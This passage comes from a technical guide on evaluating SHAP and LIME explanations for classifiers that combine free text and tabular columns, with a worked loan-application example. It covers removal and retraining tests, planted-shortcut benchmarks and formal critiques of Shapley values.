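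The advice to use mask tokens may not apply to newer models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* points out that decoder language models, which learn by predicting the next token, never see a mask symbol during pre-training.

### Proposed repairs

Hase and colleagues' main remedy is to also train the model on text with hidden tokens. Each batch contains a second copy of every text, with 50% to 95% of its tokens hidden at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on inputs with hidden tokens.

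It also lowered LIME's comprehensiveness on all five datasets in their main results, for example from 52 to 36 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues conclude that off-data inputs had made it easier to score well on the test. Another possible cause is that the extra training teaches the model to reach the same answer from whatever evidence is left, which would lower comprehensiveness even if gapped text had never been a problem. The extra training also produces a new model, so it doesn't help with a model that a lender has already deployed.

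A tester who cannot retrain the classifier can change the replacement text. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses fluent alternative texts instead of broken ones. In the loan note, the sentence could become "I moved house in March". The tester should read a sample of the rewrites, since one like "I started a new job in March" removes one piece of evidence but adds another.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which makes the altered inputs normal for the model that has to read them:

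1. Explain every input in the training and test sets.
2. In each input, replace the top-ranked share t of the features with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set, and compare it with the accuracy after random removal.

With R retrained models at each level (Hooker and colleagues used five), the result is

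$$\text{ROAR}(t)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\text{Acc}\bigl(f^{(t,r)},\,D^{(t)}_{\text{test}}\bigr)$$

where f⁽ᵗ,ʳ⁾ is the r-th model trained on the altered data. A better ranking makes accuracy fall faster.

Retraining the model after removing inputs can greatly change the result of this test. In one experiment, a network scored 76.68% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut its accuracy to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the altered images being unlike those the network was trained on. Another experiment used a simulated table in which 12 of 16 columns were useless for prediction. Removing those columns first still made accuracy fall quickly when the model wasn't retrained. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

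But retraining makes the problem of duplicates worse. If the tester removes "employed" from every application, the new model can learn to rely on "lost my job" instead, and accuracy hardly falls until both are gone. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend testing several levels of removal to find the point where accuracy drops sharply.

The retrained model can also learn from which values are missing. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained image model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. In the loan data, an explainer might rank "employed" first mainly for people who are out of work. The retrained model could then infer from a blank in that column that the applicant is unemployed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test is also biased towards blurry attributions.

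ROAR tests an explainer across a whole dataset and with retrained models, so it cannot show that one applicant's chart is right. It is also slow. At the earlier estimate of 20 minutes per explanation for an all-text classifier, explaining 10,000 training applications would take about 139 days, before any retraining. ROAR is more realistic for a table model whose output goes into a weighted average.

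### When the test shares the explainer's masker

A removal test is partly circular if it replaces removed units the same way the explainer did. C and T always occur together in model A's data, and SHAP gives C a score of 0.7. If the tester removes C with the same masker, the output falls by exactly 0.7. The explanation passes perfectly, but the test used an application with T and without C, which never occurs in the data.

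The output scale can have a similar effect. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* reports that computing KernelSHAP in log-odds significantly improved faithfulness measured in log-odds. This is to be expected, since the method was fitted to the same scale as the test.

An explanation method can also optimize the test score directly. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens, kept the set with the best score, and used it as the explanation. With the same limit on computation, this random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The score shows only that these tokens keep the model confident, because the search selected them for that property.

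A practical check is to run the test with the explainer's masker and again with a different one. If the ranking beats random order under both, the result does not depend on one kind of replacement. If it does so only under the explainer's masker, the scores may still describe the model correctly on the altered copies that masker produces, but they are weak evidence about realistic applications.

### Recent results on text

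*DeepFaith* (2025) compared explainers on text classifiers, including one for film reviews from IMDb. Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP that uses the network's gradients, appears alongside the two model-agnostic methods:

| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.890 | 0.551 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.913 | 0.508 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.832 | 0.168 |

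KernelSHAP did slightly better than LIME on both deletion and insertion. Gradient SHAP was by far the best on deletion and the worst on insertion, so the best method depended on the measure. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), a study on images, prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real input, whereas insertion starts from an artificial blank. It also found that insertion favours explanations that spread credit widely.

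### A metamorphic test on tables

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input and checks that the output changes as expected. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) applied it to SHAP and LIME. They added a fixed amount to one column at a time, rather than removing it, and compared the change in the prediction with the column's score. The models predict California house prices or red wine quality from tabular data alone. The tests covered 50 rows and every model whose error was within 15% of the best, which meant 16 models for houses and 27 for wine.

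| Failed expectation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top-ranked column moves the output more than the bottom-ranked one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Models that agree on the top column move the same way when it changes | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Models with different top columns are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
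| Changing a low-ranked column has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two scores are in proportion to their effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

Random scores would fail the first check about half the time, so both methods did much better than chance. But the check is easy to pass because it compares only the two ends of the ranking. Across all columns, the rank correlation between scores and effects was 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on houses, and only about 0.3 for both on wine.

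An exact explanation can fail the check. In a linear model, SHAP gives even an influential column a score of zero if the row's value is average, yet shifting that column still changes the output. Spieker and colleagues say that a violation calls for further analysis and need not mean that the explainer failed. They also warn that the shifts may create inputs unlike the real data.

### A removal test on hospital records

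*Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* runs a removal test on a real classifier that combines text and tabular data. The study built one model for each of four cancers at a Stockholm hospital to predict whether a patient's cancer will spread within a month. Each model joins branches for clinical notes, laboratory results, drugs and static data (demographics and other diagnoses).

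The test in the faithfulness appendix masks features in three orders (from highest to lowest SHAP score, from lowest to highest, and at random) and plots the average output. Each masked feature is replaced with the missing-value symbol for its data type. For colon, lung and prostate cancer, the output changed faster when the highest-ranked features were masked first. For breast cancer, the high-to-low and low-to-high curves nearly coincided.

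The study concludes that all four plots confirm at least moderate faithfulness. This overstates the breast cancer result, where removing the features ranked most important first made almost no difference. The study suggests that the evidence is spread evenly over many features, which is possible, but an uninformative ranking would produce the same curves. The average output also starts at around 50%, and if the patients include both predicted classes, masking evidence should lower some outputs and raise others, so plotting the average may hide effects. Tracking the output for each patient's originally predicted class would avoid this.

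The appendix does not test the study's claims about whole data types. SHAP ranked static data highest for breast cancer and drugs highest for prostate cancer, but for both cancers a model trained only on notes did better than one trained only on the top-ranked type. For breast cancer, F1 was 0.799 with notes and 0.677 with static data; for prostate cancer, it was 0.807 with notes and 0.623 with drugs. The joint models may have learned to use the notes less than they could, or the SHAP ranking may be wrong. Masking one whole data type at a time in the joint model would help distinguish these explanations.

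A separate test deleted every sentence that mentioned metastasis or contained a tumour-staging code. The colon model's F1 fell from 0.786 to 0.715, but the breast and lung results did not change. According to the study, the breast and lung test sets may have contained no such sentences. Researchers who run a removal test should therefore always report how much text they deleted.

### A procedure for words and columns

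For a mixed classifier, the tester should remove words and columns separately before removing them together:

1. Fix the model, units, output scale and a few hundred test applications. Choose the explainer's masker and one alternative.
2. Rank the units by how strongly they push towards the predicted class. (A ranking by absolute score would mix in units whose removal makes the model more confident.)
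3. Remove the top one, two, three and five clauses with all columns intact. As a baseline, remove random clauses with about the same number of tokens.
4. Replace the top one, two, three and five columns with the note intact, averaging over background rows. Use random columns as the baseline.
5. Remove the top clauses and columns together. The baseline should remove the same number of each, since a random draw from 50 clauses and 10 columns would consist mostly of text.
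6. Report each drop minus its baseline, with an interval over applications, and repeat with the alternative masker.

The tester can then compare the joint drop with the sum of the separate ones. If W is the removed text and K the removed columns, the difference is

$$I=\Delta(W\cup K)-\Delta(W)-\Delta(K)$$

where Δ is the fall in the output. Three loan models that all give C and T SHAP values of 0.3 show how to read it:

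| Loan model | Remove T | Remove C | Remove both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sign is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Each sign adds 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both signs are needed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

A positive I means the text and the columns can substitute for each other, and a negative I means the prediction depends on having both. For a weighted average of a text model and a table model, I is zero when measured on the same scale as the average.

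## Testing an explanation against a known answer

In a removal test, the tester infers which inputs matter from how the output changes, and duplicate evidence can hide the effect of removing an input. A tester can avoid this problem by constructing the model or its training data so that the right answer is known in advance, then checking whether SHAP or LIME finds it. Passages that people mark as evidence cannot replace this known answer because, as Sarpong and Commey point out, human judgements alone cannot establish what a model relies on.

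### Where a known answer comes from

The most direct way to test an explanation is to write the model by hand, like the loan models in the earlier examples. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides small neural networks with hand-set weights, so that each has one known behaviour, such as adding up its inputs or letting one input cancel another.

A tester can also generate data from a formula and train an ordinary model on it. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) uses tables generated this way, with targets that follow a linear, smoothly curved or stepped formula. But an imperfect model may have learned something other than the formula, so an explanation that disagrees with the formula could still be right about the model.

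The third way is to add a shortcut to real training data, which is an artificial feature that reveals the label. This is the most useful method for a mixed classifier because the model is a typical one and most of its input is real.

### Confirming that the model uses the shortcut

A model can ignore a planted feature even if the feature predicts the label perfectly. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found this problem in an earlier test on photographs of dogs and birds (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021). Its designers assumed the model relied on the background, but a model trained on the same data could reach high accuracy from the animal alone.

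Zhou and colleagues prevent this by reassigning the labels. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add an artificial feature according to the new label. A model that ignores this feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the original content is unrelated to the new label, so a model that gets 95% of a large test set right must be using the artificial feature.

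A tester can also change the input to check whether the model relies on the planted feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) take inputs that the model doesn't assign to the planted feature's class, add the feature, and count how many move into that class. They treat a model as relying on the feature if more than 85% move, and as not relying on it if fewer than 10% do. For the loan model, a tester would insert the planted word into the notes of applicants the model predicts will repay.

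An attribution score cannot replace this check. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that methods with SHAP's efficiency and linearity properties can give a feature a score of zero even when the output is sensitive to it.

### Models written by hand

Lee and colleagues measured how far each method's scores were from the known answer on hand-written table models. These are the mean squared errors:

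| Behaviour of the model | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the inputs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One input changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| One input cancels another | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |

All three methods were exact on weighted sums. KernelSHAP estimates the same values as Shapley sampling, which adds inputs in random orders, so the gap between their errors (0.470 and 0.055) must come from estimation error, most likely from too few masks. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the larger errors of LIME and KernelSHAP to their use of a linear model. Lee and colleagues computed the right answers by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero, and this choice may account for some of the remaining error.

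Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, report that both methods do badly on table models that switch between formulas. Their simplest model has six independent columns, each evenly distributed between −1 and 1:

$$f(X)=\begin{cases}X_1+X_2 & \text{if } X_6\le 0\\ X_3+X_4 & \text{if } X_6>0\end{cases}$$

A loan model would behave like this if it used two columns for unemployed applicants and two different ones for everyone else. For a row with a negative X₆, the right answer is X₁ and X₂, without X₆ itself. The test checks how many of those two are among the explanation's top two features. The other two models add curved terms or multiply columns together.

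| Model | Shapley values | LIME | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching sums | 41% | 53% | 97% |
| With curved terms | 30% | 43% | 86% |
| With interactions | 44% | 44% | 67% |

R-LOCO is Amoukou and Brunel's own method. It measures how much worse each prediction becomes without each column, groups rows with similar results, and gives every row its group's average.

For the first model, picking two of the five remaining columns at random would be right 40% of the time, so the reported Shapley values did no better than chance. The exact ones would do much better. For a row with a negative X₆, they are

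$$\phi_1=\tfrac34x_1,\quad \phi_2=\tfrac34x_2,\quad \phi_3=\tfrac14x_3,\quad \phi_4=\tfrac14x_4$$

because X₁ adds its full value if X₆ is already fixed and half of it otherwise, while X₃ adds nothing in the first case and half its value in the second. Ranking the columns by the size of these scores gives about 80% correct. Most of the shortfall to 41% must therefore come from the estimation or the scoring procedure, not from the definition of the Shapley value.

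The other 20% comes from the definition. SHAP credits X₃ because it compares the row with background rows where X₆ is positive and the model does use X₃. This is reasonable for explaining why an unemployed applicant's score differs from the average applicant's, but misleading if the applicant wants to know which columns affect their score while they remain unemployed.

Amoukou and Brunel also state that Shapley values can credit a feature that is irrelevant both locally and globally. But in their theorem, "globally irrelevant" means only that the feature doesn't determine which formula the model applies. X₃ counts as globally irrelevant even though the model uses it for half of all rows. A column that no formula uses and that doesn't help determine which one applies still gets a Shapley value of zero.

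### Planted words in text

The most detailed planted test on text comes from Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. It ran LIME but not SHAP. They enlarged three datasets by 20% with copies of real texts, into which they inserted invented tokens that set the label by one of three rules:

- Single token: one of two tokens is present, and each stands for one label.
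- Token in context: the same two tokens count only if a third token is also present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first sets the label.

For the last two rules, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model had to learn the combination.

They then checked that the models relied on the tokens. On new texts containing the shortcuts, models trained on the enlarged data were right 99.9% of the time on average, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data.

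These are LIME's results for BERT with 3,000 altered copies. Precision is the share of planted tokens that LIME ranked highest for the first rule, or in the top two for the others.

| Dataset | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Long film reviews | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia comments | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

LIME almost always found the token when there was only one to find, even in reviews of about 200 tokens, but it often missed one when there were two. A precision of 0.5 can mean that the method always finds one token of the pair and never the other, so Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find both.

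LIME's precision also depended on its settings. With 100 copies instead of 3,000, precision for single tokens in Wikipedia comments fell from 1.00 to 0.67. For a token in context in short reviews, precision fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when LIME hid words with BERT's mask token instead of its unknown-word token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this happened because training on the task had adjusted the unknown-word token but not the mask token. Their results come from one training run per model, so small differences mean little.

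An invented token that always gives away the label is an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews instead. In about 0.3% of the training data, they made one name occur only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Swapping the original name for one associated with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points, from an average of 77%, so the model was using the names.

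They then tested whether an explainer gave the planted name a higher score than a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two about as well as their own method, which traces the prediction through the network's attention heads, but LIME's scores were closer together. This comparison is useful alongside a rank test because it shows whether an explainer gives high scores to names in general. They did not run SHAP.

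Lee and colleagues did test SHAP methods on text. They trained a small Llama language model to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, and made a second version that responded to the trigger more reliably. The table shows the average share of the attribution that went to the trigger:

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.08 | 1.00 |
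| Shapley sampling | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The reliance check is needed because the low scores in the first column could mean either that the explainers failed or that the trigger did not control the response well enough to be the right answer. In the second column, a share of 0.14 could still rank the trigger first if the rest of the credit is spread over dozens of tokens. The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling again points to estimation error.

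Removing one token at a time gave a perfect result because nothing else in the prompt could produce the response. In the "either is enough" loan model, the same method gives zero to both C and T. An analyst who chose an explainer from this test alone would pick one that fails when the note and the table carry the same information.

### Planted signals in images

Zhou and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME only on images. The text part of their study tested attention weights and models that select their own evidence. For the image part, they took images of similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and added one of five artefacts, such as a watermark or blur, to the images of one class. They trained 100 networks this way and analysed the 70% that got over 95% of test images right. The altered area covered 40% of the image on average, so a random explanation would have put 40% of its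 attribution there, and a correct one nearly all of it. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but put only 69% there.

The explainers often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence, although a network can use either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a similar difference for features inside a language model. On 100 pairs of texts that differed by a small edit, SHAP identified inserted features much better (AUROC 0.79) than removed ones (0.52, where chance is 0.5). This matters for a mixed classifier because a missing word has no token to score, whereas a column always has a value.

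Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based methods, but not SHAP or LIME, on X-rays and dog photographs with a text tag, stripes or a blurred background as the planted signal. Their most useful result for other explainers is that an explanation can highlight a signal the model does not use. On the dog photographs, they measured how closely each explanation resembled one that highlights only the tag. For the plain gradient method, the similarity was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. Finding the planted signal is therefore weak evidence that an explainer works unless it also gives that signal a low score in a model that does not use it. The null player axiom should protect exact interventional SHAP from this error, but it does not remove sampling noise.

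They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations of its predictions. Without being told about possible artefacts, participants did not clearly reject the models that relied on one, whichever explanation method they saw. A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), disputes part of this and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown artefacts. A test with a planted artefact is easier than a real audit because the tester already knows which score to look at.

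### What the successes have in common

LIME and SHAP did best when one visible unit determined the output by itself and the effects of different units added up, as in the weighted sums and LIME's results on single tokens and actors' names. In these cases, the tester had also confirmed the model's behaviour and run the explainer on enough altered copies of the input. Results were worse when the model needed two tokens, when one input cancelled another or changed which formula applied, and when the evidence was the absence of something.

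These conditions will often fail in a mixed classifier. The note and the table may contain the same information, as in the "either is enough" model, or a column may change how a phrase affects the prediction. None of the experiments above used a model that combines text and table columns, so an analyst has to run the test on their own data.

### A test for words and columns

The following procedure adapts Bastings and colleagues' design to loan applications. It uses two invented words, "zorvex" for default and "plimtar" for repayment, and two unused branch codes, one for each outcome.

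1. Make four enlarged training sets. Each adds 20% more applications, which are copies of real ones with the planted words or codes inserted and the labels reset. In the first set, only the word sets the label. In the second, only the code does. In the third, some added applications have the word, some the code and some both, always in agreement. In the fourth, the word sets the label only if one particular branch code is also present.
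2. For the fourth set, also put the words and that code separately into ordinary applications without changing their labels, so that neither is enough alone.
3. Train the usual kind of model on each set, and one more on the original data. Check that all five do about equally well on ordinary applications.
4. Confirm reliance on new applications by swapping each planted word or code for its opposite. For the third model, do this with the other planted feature absent, since otherwise it could keep the output unchanged. For the fourth, swap the word with the code present, then replace the code with an ordinary one and check that the word no longer matters.
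5. Explain about 100 applications that contain the planted features, using the same units, masker and number of altered copies as in real use. Record the rank of each planted feature.
6. Explain the same applications with the model trained on the original data, where the planted features should rank low.

With 200 words and 10 columns as units, a random ranking puts a given planted feature first 1 time in 210, or about once in every two batches of 100 applications. It puts both members of a planted pair in the top two 1 time in 21,945. If the analyst scores 30 clauses instead of 200 words, the chance of first place rises to 1 in 40, so any reported result should include the number of units. The planted code's rank among the columns alone is also worth recording, but a random ranking of the 10 columns puts it first 1 time in 10.

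A model may fail step 4. For example, a weighted average of a text model and a table model cannot learn the fourth rule. If the model does not rely on the rule, there is no known answer to test the explainer against, so the explainer should not be counted as failing. In the third set, the model may use the word and ignore the code, in which case the right answer is the word alone.

The correct scores also differ between the two methods. Suppose the output is 0.8 when the rule for default applies and 0.2 otherwise, and LIME's weight halves with each unit removed:

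| Rule | SHAP: word, code | LIME: word, code |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 |
| Code alone | 0, 0.6 | 0, 0.6 |
| Either is enough | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Both are needed | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

LIME should therefore be less likely to rank the planted features above ordinary words when either is enough, even if the software works perfectly. SHAP's scores do not distinguish the last two rules. At the earlier estimate of 20 minutes per explanation for an all-text model, 100 explanations would take about 33 hours, which is another reason to score clauses.

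### From a planted word to natural evidence

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before explaining the real model. If an explainer can't find a word that alone determines the output, there is little reason to trust its ranking of weaker evidence under the same settings.

Success with a planted word is harder to generalise from. A planted word might raise the output by 0.6, whereas in a real 200-word note the same rise might come from twenty words that add 0.03 each. Suppose the other 180 words have no effect and each score has a sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The planted word would then score about 30 standard deviations above zero and be easy to detect. In the real note, about half of the twenty words would score below 0.03 and about 12 of the other 180 would score above it by chance, so the top of the ranking would mix evidence with noise.

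Results also vary between datasets. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tested both methods on three synthetic tables with known importance rankings. In one set of results, LIME's correctness scores were 0.99, 0.00 and 0.26, and SHAP's were 0.22, 0.32 and 0.14. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature removal on 32 tabular datasets in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They conclude that data complexity and feature distribution seem to affect the quality of explanations most, though they had no known answers and used indirect measures of quality. Both studies suggest that a good result on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how well a method will explain a loan model, so the planted features should go into the lender's own data.

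The tester can also make the planted evidence more natural. Eshuijs and colleagues varied how often the names occurred and how reliably they predicted the label. When the names appeared in only 0.1% of reviews, and only 80% of those reviews had the associated label, the wrong name still lowered accuracy by 4 points. For loan notes, the tester could replace the invented word with ten ordinary phrases that each make default slightly more likely. But the model may learn only some of the phrases, or may already associate them with default. The tester would have to measure each phrase's effect by swapping it in many notes, so the known answer would become an estimate with its own error.

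## Deciding which conclusions the scores support

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a SHAP or LIME score even when it is computed correctly and is the same on every run. They often conclude that a zero score means the model ignores the input, that changing a high-scoring input would change the decision, that a score measures a causal effect in the world, or that a larger total score for the text means the model relies more on text. Each of these conclusions can be false, and each can be tested more directly.

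### "A zero score means the input is unused"

Suppose a loan model outputs 0.5 with neither sign of unemployment, 0.8 with C alone, 0.6 with T alone and 0.3 with both. This could happen if people who write about a lost job often have redundancy pay. C raises the output by 0.3 when the phrase is absent and lowers it by 0.3 when the phrase is present. C's Shapley value is therefore (0.3 − 0.3)/2 = 0, and T's is (0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.2.

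Under SHAP's null player axiom, a unit (such as a word or a table column) that never changes the output scores zero, but a unit that scores zero may still change the output a great deal. For example, if an input has two units, C and D, and removing C raises the output by 0.3 when D is present but lowers it by 0.3 when D is absent, the two effects cancel and C's SHAP score is zero. LIME fits a linear model to the four copies of the input made by keeping or removing each unit. It also gives C a slope of zero if all four copies have equal weight, but if the weight halves with each removal, the slope is −0.1.

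Averaging over background data can produce the same cancellation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no features, a and b. It outputs 1 whenever a = 1. When a = 0, it outputs 1.5 if b = 1 and −0.5 if b = 0. For the input a = b = 1, only a change to a can alter the output. But fixing a at 1 raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 when b is unknown and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 when b is known. These changes cancel, so a scores zero, while b scores 0.25.

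*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* cites a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues mistakenly took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

An analyst can directly test whether an input affects the model's output by changing it and rerunning the model, both on the application being explained and on others. To support a claim about the model in general, the analyst could change a column's value in 300 randomly chosen applications. If the output never changes, the analyst can be 95% confident that the change would alter the output in fewer than 1% of applications. This result applies only to the replacement values the analyst tried.

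### Interaction scores between a word and a column

An interaction score measures how far the effect of one unit depends on another. For units i and j, the Shapley interaction index is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the effect of adding i when j is present, minus its effect when j is absent. With only C and T, there is one term, and the index is 0.3 − 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.6. With two units, each Shapley value is the unit's effect on its own plus half the interaction, so C's is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and T's is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

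The index has the opposite sign to the difference I in the removal test, so a negative index can mean that two units substitute for each other. It can also mean that they conflict. The "either is enough" model has an index of 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, the same as in this example, but adding the second sign changes nothing in that model, while here it pushes the risk below its starting point. The four outputs distinguish the two cases. With more units, the index is an average over many contexts, so positive and negative terms can cancel to zero, as they can in a Shapley value.

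Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, apply this index to models that combine images and text, scoring every pair of an image patch and a text token. Nothing in the calculation requires an image, so an analyst could use columns in place of patches, with a masker that handles both kinds of unit. Two details need settling first. The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2 in the denominator, which would give C and T −0.3, but its sampling estimate does not, and would give −0.6. The printed algorithm also draws every set of units with equal probability, so most sets keep about half the units, whereas the Shapley index gives every set size equal weight. (Wang and Wang say that they stratify the sampling by size, which could correct this.)

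Their results show that the scores can be computed, but are weaker evidence that the scores are right. They find four patterns, in which positive or negative interactions either help or harm the prediction. Almost any example fits one of these, because they are just the two signs combined with right and wrong answers. On two sets of questions about images, positive interactions averaged about 52% of the total strength, close to the 50% that symmetric noise would give. A better check would use a planted rule with a known interaction, such as the invented word that counts only alongside a particular branch code.

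Scoring all pairs is also slow. With 30 clauses, 10 columns, 128 sampled sets and 100 background rows, the method needs about 1.2 million model runs, or 78 minutes at 3.8 milliseconds each. Checking one suspected pair with the rest of the application intact takes 400 runs, or less than two seconds.

### "Changing a high-scoring input would change the decision"

If the lender rejects applications that score above 0.5, removing C alone would not help the applicant in the "either is enough" model, despite C's attribution score of 0.3. Only removing both C and T changes the decision.

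Researchers in formal explainability, which uses logic to derive explanations, describe this precisely. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the prediction. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, in which case it also belongs to at least one contrastive explanation. The rejected applicant's prediction has one contrastive explanation, {C, T}, and two abductive explanations, {C} and {T}.

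*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that an irrelevant feature can have the largest Shapley value. One of its examples, recast here as a loan application, has four yes/no features. The model flags an application (output 1) if the applicant applied online and exactly one of three required documents is missing. For an online applicant who supplied all three, the output is 0, and removing any one document changes it to 1. Changing the channel from online to branch leaves the output at 0, because no document is missing.

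If half of all applications are online and each document is missing half the time, independently, the average outputs are:

| Documents kept | Channel absent | Channel kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of the channel is the average of the four differences between the columns, about 0.172. Each document gets −0.120. The only feature that cannot affect this applicant's result therefore has the largest score. With a more realistic background, in which 95% of applicants supply each document, the scores shrink to 0.035 for the channel and −0.034 for each document, but their order stays the same.

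*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) had already listed several failures of this kind. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) counted them across all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one input, and in 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the highest score for at least one input. Each function has 16 inputs and is counted if any of them fails, so the failure rates per input are lower, at most 10% and 0.2%. Neither set of figures gives a rate for loan models, because trained classifiers are not a random sample of these functions.

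### Replies to the critique, and the modified scores

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the objection that relevance and attribution measure different things. It replies that if a score gives zero to a crucial feature, it is hard to see what the score could mean that would not mislead people.

The channel's score still has a meaning, because applying online makes a flag more likely while some of the documents are unknown, and the Shapley value averages over those situations. The score may help explain how the applicant differs from the average one, but not what would change their result. Huang and Marques-Silva cite an earlier claim that features with no influence on the prediction get zero. Their example refutes that claim if "influence" means influence on this applicant's prediction. It doesn't contradict the axiom, because the channel does change v. *Axiomatic Aggregations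 of Abductive Explanations* (2023) also separates the two ideas, noting that the Shapley value needs sets of features other than the smallest sufficient ones.

The critics have since narrowed their position. In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead attributes the flaws solely to the choice of value function and keeps Shapley's formula.

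*From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) describes one of the replacements critics have proposed, a value function equal to the probability that the predicted class stays the same when the features in S are fixed. This helps when the numbers used as class labels distort the average. It cannot fix the document example, where the outputs are only 0 and 1, because the probability is then either the average output or 1 minus it. The scores therefore keep their sizes and at most change sign.

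Under the value function in *The Explanation Game*, a feature gets credit when adding it to a set of features makes that set sufficient to guarantee the prediction. If v is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, each document gets 1/3 and the channel gets 0. Adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones. A feature therefore scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant, a property that *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) requires of any value function.

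These scores still don't show which single change would help an applicant. C and T get 0.5 each whether either sign alone is enough for rejection or both are needed. The scores also don't reflect changes in risk that don't cross the cut-off, such as a rise from 0.2 to 0.45. A set of columns is sufficient only if no possible free-text note could change the decision, and an analyst can test only a sample of those notes.

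Searching directly for contrastive explanations is a simpler way to learn what would change a decision. With 30 clauses and 10 columns, there are 40 single changes and 780 pairs. If each unit has one replacement value, testing them all takes 820 model runs, or about three seconds at the earlier speed. The replacements should be ones the applicant could plausibly have, since an explanation that relies on an impossible application doesn't help them.

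### Small changes and the impossibility theorem

An applicant may want to know whether a small increase in a column with many values, such as income, would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that SHAP scores alone cannot reliably answer this. The result covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for Shapley's efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

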